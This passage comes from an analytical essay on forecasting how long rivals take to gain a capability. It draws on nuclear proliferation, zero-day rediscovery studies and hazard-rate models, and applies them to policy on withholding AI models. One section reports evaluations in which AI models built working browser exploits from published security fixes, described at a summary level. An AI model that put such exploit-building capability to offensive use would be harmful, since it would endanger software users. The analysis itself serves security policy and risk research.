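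In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell tested the variables that this literature had proposed. He checked whether each variable's effect held up when the rest of the model changed, and whether the variable helped predict cases not used to fit the model. Few variables passed, and the models improved predictions only a little. Threats and protectors may still matter, since historians can support that idea with detailed evidence from individual countries. But the models' coefficients are a poor basis for forecasting when a particular state will get the bomb.

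Technical ability is not enough to forecast the spread of nuclear weapons. PNNL, a US government laboratory, tested its own models against Singh and Way's record of which states were uninterested in nuclear weapons and which were exploring, pursuing or acquiring them. Its models predicted better with both social and technical factors than with technical factors alone, though the laboratory acknowledged that the models were not perfectly calibrated.

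### States that decide not to try

The six countries that Bethe and Seitz considered in a 1946 article as possible builders of the bomb show how much can depend on a state's decisions. Russia, France and China built one, though France and China took well over five years. Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland still have none after 80 years. Sweden and Switzerland both studied nuclear weapons seriously and then decided not to build them, so it would be misleading to describe either as a slow rival that has been unlucky so far.

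A constant hazard does not allow for such states. It also makes the rate depend only on the rival, although other governments can change it. The US pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work in the 1970s while helping to protect both. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after negotiations with the US and Britain. Other governments can also raise the rate, as when Pakistan committed itself to building a bomb after losing a war to India in 1971.

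Separating the decision to try from the work that follows also helps to compare policies. Suppose a state has a 0.01 yearly hazard of starting a programme and, once it has started, a 0.10 yearly hazard of succeeding. Its chance of having the bomb within 30 years is 18%. Export controls that halve the success rate reduce this to 13%, and a security guarantee that halves the rate of starting reduces it to 10%. Once a programme exists, the guarantee has no effect in this model, while the export controls reduce the chance of success within the next five years from 39% to 22%.

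Restraint of this kind probably protects less against the spread of AI capabilities. Sweden would have needed years to build reactors and a plutonium plant, and could have stopped at many points. But an actor that would never have started its own AI programme can download published weights.

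## Secret software vulnerabilities: how often others find the same flaw

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, too few to show whether a constant hazard is realistic. Secret software flaws provide hundreds of cases. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw unknown to the software's maker (a zero-day vulnerability) can report it or keep it for breaking into other people's computers. If the agency keeps it, the flaw stays unfixed, and a foreign agency or a criminal group may find it too. The US government decides which flaws to keep through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, partly by guessing how soon someone else will find each one.

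The exponential model should also suit flaws better than bombs, because the flaw already exists and a rival may find it on the first day. If the hazard isn't constant for flaws, it is unlikely to be constant for a rival that has to build reactors or train a model.

### Two studies from 2017

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report by Ablon and Bogart (2017), studied 207 exploits that a private research group collected between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart call the group BUSBY and think its collection resembles what a sophisticated state might hold. They measure an exploit's life from when BUSBY finds the flaw to when an outsider makes it public, usually with a patch.

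Ablon and Bogart kept 127 exploits for the survival analysis, leaving out, among others, flaws in abandoned software and flaws that had disappeared when programmers revised the code. By March 2016, outsiders had found 63 of the 127, and the other 64 were censored observations. Half the exploits lasted less than 5.1 years, a quarter less than 1.5, and a quarter more than 9.5. To estimate the mean, Ablon and Bogart had to extend the survival curve beyond their data, using an exponential distribution with a hazard of 0.145 a year. This gives a mean of 6.9 years, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 8.8.

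They also calculated a "collision rate" for an agency that checks its stockpile once a year and throws out the exploits whose flaws have become public. The rate is the share of the stockpile thrown out, and in the median year it was 5.76%.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a Harvard study, looked for duplicate reports of the same flaw in software makers' records. Its sample has 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. A flaw counted as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it independently. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered, with rates of 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

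OpenSSL's rate was only 3.5%, but its records are incomplete. They list only one of the two teams that found Heartbleed, OpenSSL's most famous flaw, within days of each other in 2014. An earlier version of the Harvard study, described in The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*, gave overall rates of 15 to 20%. Herr and colleagues lowered these rates after correcting errors, including duplicates that Google's testing software had generated.

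### Why the rates differ

Herr and colleagues reject RAND's collision rate of about 6% a year as too low. RAND's own hazard rate of 0.145 a year implies a 13.5% chance (1 − e^(−0.145)) that a flaw becomes public within a year, which is more than twice as high. The collision rate is lower partly because it is a median, so a few years with unusually high rates hardly affect it. The stockpile used to calculate it also includes exploits that the survival analysis left out, such as those whose flaws had disappeared when the code was revised.

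The difference matters more over longer periods. A yearly chance of 5.76% corresponds to a hazard of −ln(1 − 0.0576), or 0.059 a year, so the probability that the flaw is still secret after ten years is e^(−0.59), or 55%. The table shows the same calculation for the other rates.

| Source of the rate | Found within a year | Hazard per year | Still secret after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, yearly collision rate | 5.8% | 0.059 | 55% |
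| RAND, fitted hazard | 13.5% | 0.145 | 23% |
| Harvard, all software | 12.7% | 0.136 | 26% |
| Harvard, Android | 21.9% | 0.247 | 8% |

RAND's survival curve shows 20% of vulnerabilities still secret after ten years, with a 95% interval of 4 to 44%. This is consistent with the fitted hazard, but the interval excludes the 55% implied by the collision rate, so the collision rate is a poor basis for long forecasts.

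The match between 13.5% and 12.7% is partly luck, because the two studies measure different things. The RAND study compared flaws held by one private group, BUSBY, with those known to the public. BUSBY chose flaws that it could turn into working exploits, most of them in closed-source software. The Harvard study by Herr and colleagues counted any serious flaw in open-source software, whether or not anyone could easily exploit it, and its duplicates can involve any two parties, including the software maker's own staff.

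The observation windows differ even more. RAND could follow an exploit for over a decade. In the Harvard data, the window for each flaw closes when the maker publishes a fix, because people then have little reason to report the flaw again. Someone connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that a fix can come in as little as seven days. Herr and colleagues think these short windows probably make their rates too low.

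Neither study observes the rediscoveries that most worry critics of secrecy, those by a hostile agency that also keeps the flaw secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's data, in which a flaw known to both American and Chinese spies would still count as secret. The rediscovery rate also leaves out theft. A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and a flaw the agency had known about made the WannaCry worm possible.

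### The hazard in the first year

Ablon and Bogart chose the exponential distribution because the hazard in their data looked roughly constant, given wide margins of error. But their life table suggests a higher hazard in the first year, when outsiders found 26 of the flaws. If each exploit that dropped out during a year counts as half a year of observation, the first year covers about 112 exploit-years. A hazard of 0.145 would then predict 16 finds, with only about a 1.5% chance of 26 or more. In later years, outsiders found 37 flaws in about 322 exploit-years. The hazard was therefore about 0.23 in the first year and averaged about 0.115 afterwards, with no clear trend in the later years.

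A mixture of easy-to-find and hard-to-find flaws would produce this pattern, because people find the easy ones first. BUSBY's nine purchased exploits may have relied on easy ones. Code revisions eliminated two, and the flaws behind the other seven became public after 1.4 years on average. However, Ablon and Bogart found no significant difference in survival by type of flaw, platform, or whether the source code was open or closed. An agency therefore can't easily tell which of its flaws are easy to find.

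Another explanation is that people search in the same places at the same time. Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, exploited flaws in font handling. When researchers learned this, so many of them looked for similar flaws that they nearly eliminated the class. The Heartbleed flaw had been in OpenSSL for years before two teams found it in the same few days.

Because the hazard falls over time, an agency's old secrets are safer than its new ones. At the later rate of 0.115 a year, a flaw that has survived its first year will stay secret for another 8.7 years on average, compared with 6.9 years under the memoryless model.

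The Harvard data seem to show a much steeper fall in the rate of rediscovery. Of the Chrome flaws, 6.9% had a duplicate within one month, 9.5% within three months and 10.2% within a year. Taken literally, these figures imply a hazard of 0.86 a year in the first month and 0.01 a year from the fourth month to the twelfth.

But the curve would flatten even if the hazard were constant, because rediscoveries are no longer recorded once a flaw is fixed. Suppose Google publishes fixes at random times, after one month on average. With a constant rediscovery hazard of 1.36 a year, 6.9% of flaws would then be rediscovered within one month, 9.8% within three and 10.2% within a year, almost exactly what Herr and colleagues found. At that hazard, 74% of the flaws would be rediscovered within a year if nobody fixed them. The Chrome data are therefore compatible with a yearly rate of 10% or 74%, depending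 on the assumptions about fixes, and can't be used to determine whether the hazard is constant.

### When to use a flaw and when to disclose it

Axelrod and Iliev's *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014) considers an attacker who already holds a secret flaw. Using the flaw may reveal it, but if the attacker waits, someone else may find and fix it. The attacker knows the stakes this year but not in later years.

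Axelrod and Iliev define Persistence, P, as the chance that the flaw is still usable next year if the attacker doesn't use it. Stealth, S, is the same chance if the attacker does. Under a constant hazard, P is e^(−λ). The best policy is to use the flaw only when the stakes reach some threshold. Let p be the chance that they do so in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w the value of a gain next year relative to one now. The flaw is then worth

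V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV.

The first term covers years in which the attacker uses the flaw, and the second covers years of waiting. Solving for V gives

V = pG/[1 − wP + pw(P − S)].

In one example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, and S is half of P. If P is 0.1, the attacker should use the flaw on any roll. If P is 0.9, the attacker should wait for a 3 or higher, and if P is 1, for a 4 or higher.

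Axelrod and Iliev assumed that P was close to 1 for browser flaws, because an earlier study had found duplicates for only 3 to 5% of them over three years. The 2017 studies suggest lower values, but the disagreement between them hardly affects this decision. RAND's collision rate gives a P of 0.94, and its fitted hazard gives 0.87. The best threshold is 3 for both, and the value of the flaw differs by about 10% between them. Android's rate gives a P of 0.78, which lowers the best threshold to 2, though 2 is only barely better than 3.

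An attack that needs several flaws is less durable, because fixing any one of them may stop it. Stuxnet used four. If each flaw has a hazard of 0.145 a year and the finds are independent, the total hazard is 0.58 a year and P is 0.56. Axelrod and Iliev argue that low Persistence, good Stealth and very high stakes gave the attackers strong reason to use Stuxnet as soon as possible, which they apparently did.

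Ablon and Bogart give arguments for a government keeping flaws secret and for disclosing them. A low rediscovery rate may mean that flaws are plentiful, so that fixing one does little for users, or that they are very hard to find. Either would be a reason to keep them secret. The argument for disclosure is that even a small chance of rediscovery justifies it if an attack could do severe damage. Measuring the rate more precisely would not settle this disagreement.

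*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public planner who wants the flaw fixed. The planner gives the software's maker a protected period to prepare a patch, then publishes the flaw. Makers typically patch more slowly than is best for society, because their customers bear much of the damage. The planner can hurry them by shortening the period, but publishing a flaw before a patch exists exposes every user.

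A long protected period is riskier when others may find the same flaw. The chance that someone else finds it within 90 days is 3.5% at a hazard rate of 0.145 a year, but 28% at a rate of 1.36 a year, which would fit the Chrome data. A planner who believes the higher rate has a much stronger reason to set a short deadline.

### Copying a published fix

AI has shortened the time an attacker needs to exploit a flaw that someone else has revealed. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, publishes security fixes in its source code before users receive them and describes them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). An attacker who recognises such a fix can work out the flaw and exploit it while users still have the old version.

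*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether an open-weight model could do this. The team gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. Including preliminary tests, the team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox and about the same on Chrome, where the attacks failed.

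By comparison, Ablon and Bogart estimated that finding a flaw took about a month, building the exploit took a median of 22 days, and the labour for one exploit cost about $30,000. GLM-5.3 had an easier task because each fix showed where to look.

Mythos Preview, a closed model, had already done the same work faster. Anthropic reported that the model built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. The first was ready within an hour of the fix being published, 18 days before users could get the patched version, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*.

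Copying and rediscovery need separate models. A rival who copies can start only when the fix is published, and the delay after that depends mostly on how long it takes to build an exploit from the fix. A flaw that an agency keeps secret has no published fix, so faster copying doesn't help rivals find it sooner. An analyst who counted copied exploits as rediscoveries would greatly overestimate how likely rivals are to find a secret flaw in a given period.

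Faster copying makes the days after a disclosure more dangerous. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but if a fix becomes public just after one update and an attacker needs two days to build an attack from it, users are exposed for the remaining five. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

Some cases fall between copying and rediscovery. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of AI agents finding a flaw before its patch was public, given only a rough idea of what the flaw involved. Such agents need a hint, but a hint is much harder to keep secret than source code.

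### Rediscovery by AI models

The Epoch AI test also included a case closer to rediscovery. Attacks on the latest versions of Firefox needed a separate, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. GLM-5.3 found this flaw afresh each time, according to a Russian-language summary of the study, and Mozilla fixed it after Epoch AI reported it. If a model finds the same flaw every time, the flaw will probably stay secret only until someone else gives that model the same task. Two people using the same model are therefore not independent searchers.

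AI models have also found many new flaws without a fix to guide them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in Firefox within two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025. Mythos Preview then found 271 more, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found another 81 (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

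These counts do not give a rediscovery rate, since Mozilla had already fixed the 271 flaws and GPT-6 Cyber couldn't find them again. If all 81 flaws existed when Mythos Preview searched, and no others remain, then Mythos Preview found 271 of 352, or roughly 77%. A secret flaw of average difficulty would then have had about a 23% chance of surviving that one search, the same as its chance of surviving ten years at RAND's hazard rate.

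The true share is probably lower, because Firefox surely has more flaws and an agency's flaws may be harder to find than most. But even a search that found only a quarter of all flaws would match two years at the old rate.

AI may also remove one reason RAND's collision rate was so low. Ablon and Bogart suggested that private exploit builders and public bug hunters were looking for different flaws with different methods. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Mozilla has found no category of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't, and that the model has found no flaw that an elite researcher couldn't have found. If so, AI models find the same kinds of flaws as the agencies' own experts.

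AI may change when others find the same flaw, as well as how often. If developers run each new model over the same code, flaws will become public in batches. Attackers who depend on open-weight models, which Barry puts six to seven months behind on hacking tests, would repeat the search later, when software makers may already have fixed many of the flaws it can find.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the RAND or Harvard measurements. A direct test would give two teams with different models the same unpatched code and count the flaws both find. Agencies could also check how many of their secret flaws others have found with the new models and reported, though they would probably not publish the result.

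Until someone measures the rate of rediscovery, holders of secret flaws will act on guesses about it. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, an attacker should use a flaw, however low the stakes, once P falls below about 0.5. P is the chance that an unused flaw will still work a year later, so this threshold is equivalent to a hazard of about 0.7 a year. Attackers who expect AI to expose their stockpiles therefore have a reason to use them now, even against minor targets, so better tools for defenders could cause more attacks at first.

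## How other distributions change long-run forecasts and policy choices

Of these cases, secret software flaws come closest to a constant hazard, but even their hazard seems to fall after the first year. The others depart from a constant hazard in different directions.

| Case | Rival | Apparent shape of the hazard | Do some never acquire it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld AI model (Commey) | Sophisticated adversaries | Constant, by assumption | No, by assumption |
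| Open-weight AI models | Developers that publish weights | Near zero for about two months, then rising | Unknown; the newest closed models are still unmatched |
| AI hacking ability in 2026 | Other developers | Too few cases to tell | Unknown |
| Research races | Competing firms | Constant in early models, often rising with stages or experience in later ones | Yes, some firms quit |
| Nuclear weapons | States | Zero for some years, then low and different for each state | Yes, most capable states |
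| Secret software flaws | Researchers, spies, criminals | Higher in the first year, then roughly constant | Probably, since code revisions remove some flaws first |

The early hazard rate matters most to a developer planning the next few months. The decision to withhold a model permanently depends more on the tail of the distribution, which is the chance that a rival still lacks the capability after many years.

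### Waits with the same mean

Commey's sophisticated adversary has a hazard rate of 0.95 a year, which gives a mean wait of 1.05 years. The next table shows the chance that the rival still lacks the capability under different distributions with that same mean.

| Distribution | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Three-step Erlang | 96% | 46% | 8% | under 0.01% |
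| Exponential | 79% | 39% | 15% | 0.9% |
| Weibull with a falling hazard (shape 0.6) | 58% | 29% | 15% | 3.9% |

The exponential and Erlang probabilities differ by only seven percentage points after one year, but after five years the exponential probability is more than a hundred times the Erlang one. The exponential and Weibull probabilities are almost equal at two years and differ by a factor of more than four at five. An analyst who knows only how many rivals had succeeded within two years couldn't choose between those two distributions.

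The early differences between distributions affect deadlines. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a lab can delay a milestone by at most 12 months, the estimated time a rival would need to catch up. Suppose the lab wants a 90% chance of finishing its safety work before the rival arrives. If the rival needs exactly 12 months, the lab can use the whole year. If 12 months is instead the rival's mean time, the lab has 4.4 months under a three-step Erlang distribution and 38 days under an exponential distribution.

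Some published AI forecasts have much longer tails than an exponential distribution. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites AI Futures Model forecasts for the stretch of AI progress it covers, with medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. An exponential with an 18-month median has a 90th percentile of only five years. The forecasts are for AI progress in general rather than for a rival catching up, but if a rival has to make the same progress, its catch-up time could have a similarly long tail.

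### When nobody knows the rate

Uncertainty about the rate changes the five-year forecast far more than the choice between one step and three. Suppose an analyst gives equal odds to a hazard of 1.8 a year and one of 0.1 a year. The average is still 0.95, but the chance that the rival lacks the capability after five years is

½(e^(−9) + e^(−0.5)) = 30%,

compared with 0.9% at a known rate of 0.95. Almost all of the 30% comes from the slow rate. The expected wait is 5.3 years, because a rival with the slow rate needs ten years on average.

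An analyst who replaces an uncertain rate with its average will be far too confident that the rival will succeed within a few years. The error is small at first. After three months, the uncertain rate gives an 81% chance that the rival still lacks the capability, and the average rate gives 79%.

If two years pass without success, the probability of the slow rate rises from 50% to 97%. The analyst's estimate of the current hazard falls from 0.95 to 0.15 a year, and the expected remaining wait rises from 5.3 years to 9.7. The chance of success within the next year falls from 46% to 12%. If the rate were known to be 0.95, that chance would be 61% every year.

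Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works out the case where every rate between zero and some maximum K is equally likely. The survival function is then

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt),

and once t is large compared with 1/K, the hazard is close to 1/t. With K = 1.9, which again makes the average rate 0.95, there is an 11% chance that the rival still lacks the capability after five years. If it does, the hazard is about 0.2 a year and the median remaining wait is another five years. This is a form of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last longer still.

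The effect continues indefinitely only if the rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. In the example with two rates, the hazard falls towards 0.1 a year and levels off, so the forecast eventually becomes exponential again.

Ord also describes a method by the physicist Richard Gott that uses only the time elapsed so far. If the present is a random moment in something's total lifespan, there is a 95% chance that it falls in the middle 95% of that lifespan, in which case the remaining time is between 1/39 and 39 times the elapsed time. Gott applied this to the 44 Broadway plays running on the day the method was published, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 fell within the range. For a rival that has gone two years without a capability, the range runs from 19 days to 78 years. That is correct but of very little use to a planner, who nearly always has better evidence about the rival's staff,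 chips and intentions. Ord similarly notes that estimating that people will live as long again as they already have is right on balance but usually far off for any one person.

### Why pooled hazards fall

In any mixture of exponential waits, as with Proschan's aircraft, the hazard of the whole group at time t is the average rate among the members still waiting:

h(t) = E[λe^(−λt)]/E[e^(−λt)].

Differentiating gives

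h′(t) = −Var(λ, given T > t).

The pooled hazard therefore falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates among the remaining rivals. A variance can't be negative, so the pooled hazard never rises, and it stops falling only when all the remaining rivals have the same rate. The same formula applies to a single rival if the variance describes an analyst's uncertainty about that rival's rate.

When the rates follow a gamma distribution with average λ and variance σ²λ², the survival function is

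S(t) = (1 + σ²λt)^(−1/σ²).

At an average rate of 0.95, the chance that the rival is still waiting after five years is 9% if σ² is 0.5, 17% if it is 1 and 31% if it is 2. With σ² at 0.8, the gamma mixture has the same average and variance as the mixture of 1.8 and 0.1, but the five-year chance is 14% under the gamma mixture and 30% under the other. Two analysts can therefore agree on the average rate and its variance but make long-run forecasts that differ by a factor of two, because they disagree about how likely a very slow rate is. A forecaster should think hardest about that probability.

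Pooling can also produce a hazard that falls and then rises. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) proves that this happens when a one-step group with a constant hazard is pooled with a several-step group whose hazard rises. For example, suppose half of all rivals can steal a model, at a hazard of 4 a year, and the other half have to build it in four steps that average six months each. The pooled hazard starts at 2.0 a year and falls to about 0.46 after nine months, when nearly all the thieves have succeeded. It then rises to 0.90 by two years, as more builders finish. An official who relaxed after nine months because acquisitions had slowed would be unprepared for the builders' acquisitions.

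### Slow rivals and rivals that never succeed

A group in which some rivals never succeed can look almost the same for years as a group in which some are slow. For example, a group in which 30% never succeed and the rest have a hazard of 0.95 a year can look like the even mixture of hazards of 1.8 and 0.1 a year.

| Still without the capability after | Rates of 1.8 and 0.1 | 30% never succeed |
|---|---|---|
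| 1 year | 54% | 57% |
| 2 years | 42% | 40% |
| 5 years | 30% | 31% |
| 10 years | 18% | 30% |
| 20 years | 7% | 30% |

Five years of data would hardly distinguish the two groups, but their long-run forecasts are very different. In the group where some rivals never succeed, a rival that has not succeeded after five years has a 98% chance of never succeeding. In the group with slow rivals, such a rival will almost certainly succeed eventually, taking about ten more years on average.

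Sweden and Switzerland decided not to build a nuclear bomb, and an analyst who knew that in 1970 did not need to wait another fifty years to see whether they were merely slow. This suggests that evidence about whether a rival is trying is more useful than several extra years of watching for success when distinguishing slow rivals from those that will never obtain a capability.

### Access time and the case for release

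For any distribution of the acquisition time T, Commey's measure of discounted access is

A = E[e^(−ρT)]/ρ.

The numerator, the share of the discounted future during which the adversary has the capability, depends on the whole distribution of T, not only on its mean. The table uses Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year. Its last column shows the chance that, if the developer never releases the model publicly, defenders with a deployment rate of μ = 2.5 finish patching before the adversary gets a substitute.

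| Distribution of the adversary's wait | Share of the discounted future with the capability | Share after two years without success | Head start works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay of 1.05 years | 0.69 | – | 93% |
| Three-step Erlang, mean 1.05 years | 0.71 | 0.86 | 85% |
| Exponential, mean 1.05 years | 0.73 | 0.73 | 72% |
| Rate of 1.8 or 0.1, equal odds | 0.53 | 0.24 | 77% |
| 30% never succeed, others have a rate of 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 81% |

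For a given mean wait, a less predictable wait gives the adversary more access, because discounting makes the gain from succeeding early larger than the loss from succeeding late by the same amount. But the difference between 0.69 and 0.73 is only about 40 days of discounted access, so by this measure, using the wrong distribution shape matters little if the mean is right.

When the rate is uncertain, an exponential matched to a mean can misstate the adversary's share. The mixture of rates 1.8 and 0.1 has an average rate of 0.95 and a mean wait of 5.3 years, and it gives the adversary a share of 0.53. An exponential with the same average rate gives 0.73, and one with the same mean wait gives 0.35. An analyst should calculate the share for each possible rate and then average the results.

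Uncertainty about the adversary's rate can reverse access inversion. Commey's defenders, with a known rate of 0.70, have the capability for 0.67 of the discounted future. An adversary with a known rate of 0.95 has it for 0.73, but an adversary whose rate is either 1.8 or 0.1 has it for only 0.53. Restriction then favours the defenders, even though the adversary has the higher average rate. Commey's result that the discount rate never affects which side has more access also fails. The adversary again has more access if the discount rate, ρ, is above 1.94 a year, a rate that would suit a planner who cares mainly about the next six months.

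The waiting-time distribution can also change whether releasing a model is better than controlling it. In Commey's linear version, release is better under any distribution if the adversary's share exceeds θ, the part of adversary harm that the other effects of release do not offset. In the earlier example θ was 0.6, so release is better for the three distributions with a mean wait of 1.05 years, and control is better for the other two. If θ were 0.7, control would also be better under a fixed delay, while release would remain better under the exponential and, narrowly, the Erlang.

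The policy ranking is more stable in the full four-policy model. Averaging Commey's formulas over rates of 1.8 and 0.1, with every other input at its baseline value, raises the welfare of controlled access from −1.46 to −1.20. Safeguarded release stays at −1.11 because everyone gets the model immediately, so the adversary's rate has no effect. A two-year defender-first window still ranks first, at −1.01. Uncertainty about the rate closes about three quarters of the gap between controlled access and safeguarded release without changing the ranking.

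The discount rate can be uncertain too. Ord points out that the mathematics is identical, and that the economist Martin Weitzman used it in 1998 to argue for discount rates that fall over time. If ρ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6, a day five years from now has an average weight of 33%, compared with 17% if ρ is known to be 0.35. Long-run effects such as the irreversibility of publishing weights then count for more.

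### Head starts and the earliest dates

A head start depends much more on the shape of the distribution than total access does. If the adversary succeeds at time T, defenders with a constant deployment rate μ are still unfinished with probability e^(−μT). The chance that they finish first is therefore

1 − E[e^(−μT)].

This is the same kind of average as the adversary's share of access, with μ in place of ρ. Early dates count for much more here because μ is 2.5 and ρ is only 0.35. In the first three months, before most defenders have finished, an exponential adversary has a 21% chance of success and a three-step Erlang adversary has a 4% chance, so the head start works 72% of the time against the first and 85% of the time against the second. It works 93% of the time against an adversary with a fixed delay.

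The shape of the distribution of the adversary's wait hardly matters if defenders are slow. In Commey's cautionary case, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and the adversary's mean wait is three months. An unlimited head start then works 11% of the time if the adversary's wait is exponential and 12% if it is fixed, so knowing the exact date of the adversary's success would help defenders little.

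A developer that faces both theft and independent development should calculate the two separately, because theft could happen at any moment, while independent development takes a minimum time. If theft has a constant hazard of 0.20 a year and the adversary can build its own model in exactly 1.5 years, an unlimited head start works 91% of the time. Preventing all theft would raise this to 98%.

### Common shocks

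Assuming that rivals succeed independently can distort a forecast even if every individual rate is right. Suppose ten rivals each have a hazard of 0.30 a year. If their waits are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds within a year. If half of each rate comes from a single event that would give all ten the capability, such as a public release of weights, the chance is 81%. If the entire rate comes from that event, the chance is 26%. The expected number of successful rivals after a year is 2.6 in all three cases. If a capability is dangerous even when only one rival has it, shared events therefore make the first year safer than a model with independent waits suggests. They also make it more likely that all the rivals get the capability at once, which is worse if harm grows with the number of attackers.

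A common shock also ends any lead that one actor has over another. An adversary that has just stolen a model can expect to stay ahead of Commey's defenders for 1.43 years, because the defenders obtain the capability at a rate of 0.70 a year. If other developers might also publish an equivalent model, at a rate of 1 a year, the defenders' total rate rises to 1.70 a year and the expected lead falls to seven months.

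The rates often already include the shock. If 0.30 of each side's rate represents the same publication, the lead begins less often but lasts just as long, so the time during which only the adversary has the capability falls from 0.45 to 0.36 discounted years. In Commey's full model, this reduces the harm from sophisticated adversaries under control only from 1.62 to 1.58, so leaving the shock out does not change the baseline ranking.

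### Time without a success as a reason to change policy

If a rival's hazard is known and constant, a year without success is no reason to change a decision. The rival's share of the discounted future is 0.73 on the first day and still 0.73 after two years of failure. If withholding the model was right at the start, it remains right until something else changes, such as θ. The rival's waiting time therefore gives no basis for choosing an expiry date in advance.

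A rising hazard can justify a time limit on control. For the three-step adversary, the share grows from 0.71 at the start to 0.83 after a year without success, because the rival has probably completed some steps by then. If θ is 0.8, control is better for about the first six months and release is better afterwards. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows a similar pattern without a random wait. In one of its scenarios, 24 months of compliance with an agreement on restraint shortens a follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 5.8, and the last supportable date for a review is about month 19.

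An uncertain rate has the opposite effect. With possible rates of 1.8 and 0.1, the adversary's share falls from 0.53 to 0.24 after two years without success, because the lack of success means the adversary is probably slow. This evidence changes the policy ranking in Commey's full model. If neither side has the capability by then, controlled access scores −0.80 from that point on, compared with −0.86 for a further two-year window and −1.11 for safeguarded release. Controlled access was well behind both at the start, and only the evidence about the adversary has changed since.

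A developer therefore has to know why it expects the hazard to change before it can interpret a long wait. If a rival is visibly hiring staff, buying chips and releasing better models, a long wait probably means the rival is close to the capability. If nobody has seen the rival make progress, the same wait is better evidence that it is slow or has given up.

Commey proposes tying a defender-first release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected assets, rather than to a date. This fits the constant-hazard model well, because the adversary's position in that model is the same every day, while the head start has served its main purpose once defenders have deployed their patches. Milestones are also less sensitive to errors about the adversary's distribution, but if defenders are very slow, the developer might never release the AI model.

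### The exponential as a default

With few data, there is a good case for starting with a constant hazard, which makes the time to acquisition exponentially distributed. A modeller who has seen three acquisitions can estimate one rate poorly, and estimating a shape as well would mostly fit noise. The exponential also has the greatest entropy of all distributions for a positive quantity with a given mean, so it adds roughly the least information beyond that mean. A modeller needs a reason to choose another shape, such as a known build time.

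The errors from ignoring growth in a rival's hazard and from ignoring uncertainty about its starting value may also partly cancel. Suppose the hazard grows by a factor of 2.5 a year as costs fall, and its starting value is equally likely to be anything from zero to 0.2 a year. The forecast hazard begins at 0.1 and reaches about 0.84 after three years without success. It then levels off near 0.92, because continued failure is increasing evidence that the rival started from a low rate, which offsets the growth in that rate. Ord shows more generally that uncertainty produces a Lindy effect if each hazard grows as a power of time, but not if it grows exponentially. Commey's constant 0.95 would approximate this rival's hazard fairly well after the third year, but would be much too high in the first.

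Simple statistics based on the exponential can also be safe when the true distribution is different. If five rivals have each gone two years without success, a constant hazard above 0.30 a year would have produced that result less than 5% of the time. The same limit applies to today's hazard if the hazard has been falling, because higher rates earlier would have made the result even less likely. Barlow, Proschan and Scheuer (1966), in *Statistical Estimation Procedures for the "Burn-In" Process*, prove this kind of limit for equipment whose weakest items fail early. The limit does not hold for a rising hazard, so it can't rule out a high hazard today for a rival whose chance of success grows as it builds what it needs.

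The case for the default is much weaker when many rivals have not yet obtained the capability. Barlow and Proschan (1966), in *Exponential Life Test Procedures when the Distribution has Monotone Failure Rate*, found that the usual estimate of the mean works well for large, complete samples. If the test ends early, the estimate is too high for a rising hazard and too low for a falling one. The bias can be large. For example, if many rivals follow the three-step distribution with a mean of 1.05 years and an analyst stops watching after six months, dividing the total time waited by the number of successes gives an estimated mean of 2.7 years. For the mixture of 1.8 and 0.1, whose true mean is 5.3 years, the same method gives 1.3. The developer would greatly overestimate the delay it was gaining in the first case and greatly underestimate it in the second.

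An exponential with an uncertain rate is usually a better default than one with a single rate. It keeps the simple formulas, which the analyst only has to average over a few plausible values of λ. It also avoids the near certainty of success within five years that a single rate of 0.95 implies. It still needs an initial period of zero hazard for a rival with a long build time.

### A change of mind about AI agents

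Toby Ord defended a constant hazard as a default and later gave it up, but that debate was about how likely an AI agent is to fail as a task gets longer. Time there means how long the task would take a human, and the event is the agent's failure, so the results provide no evidence about how fast a rival acquires a capability.

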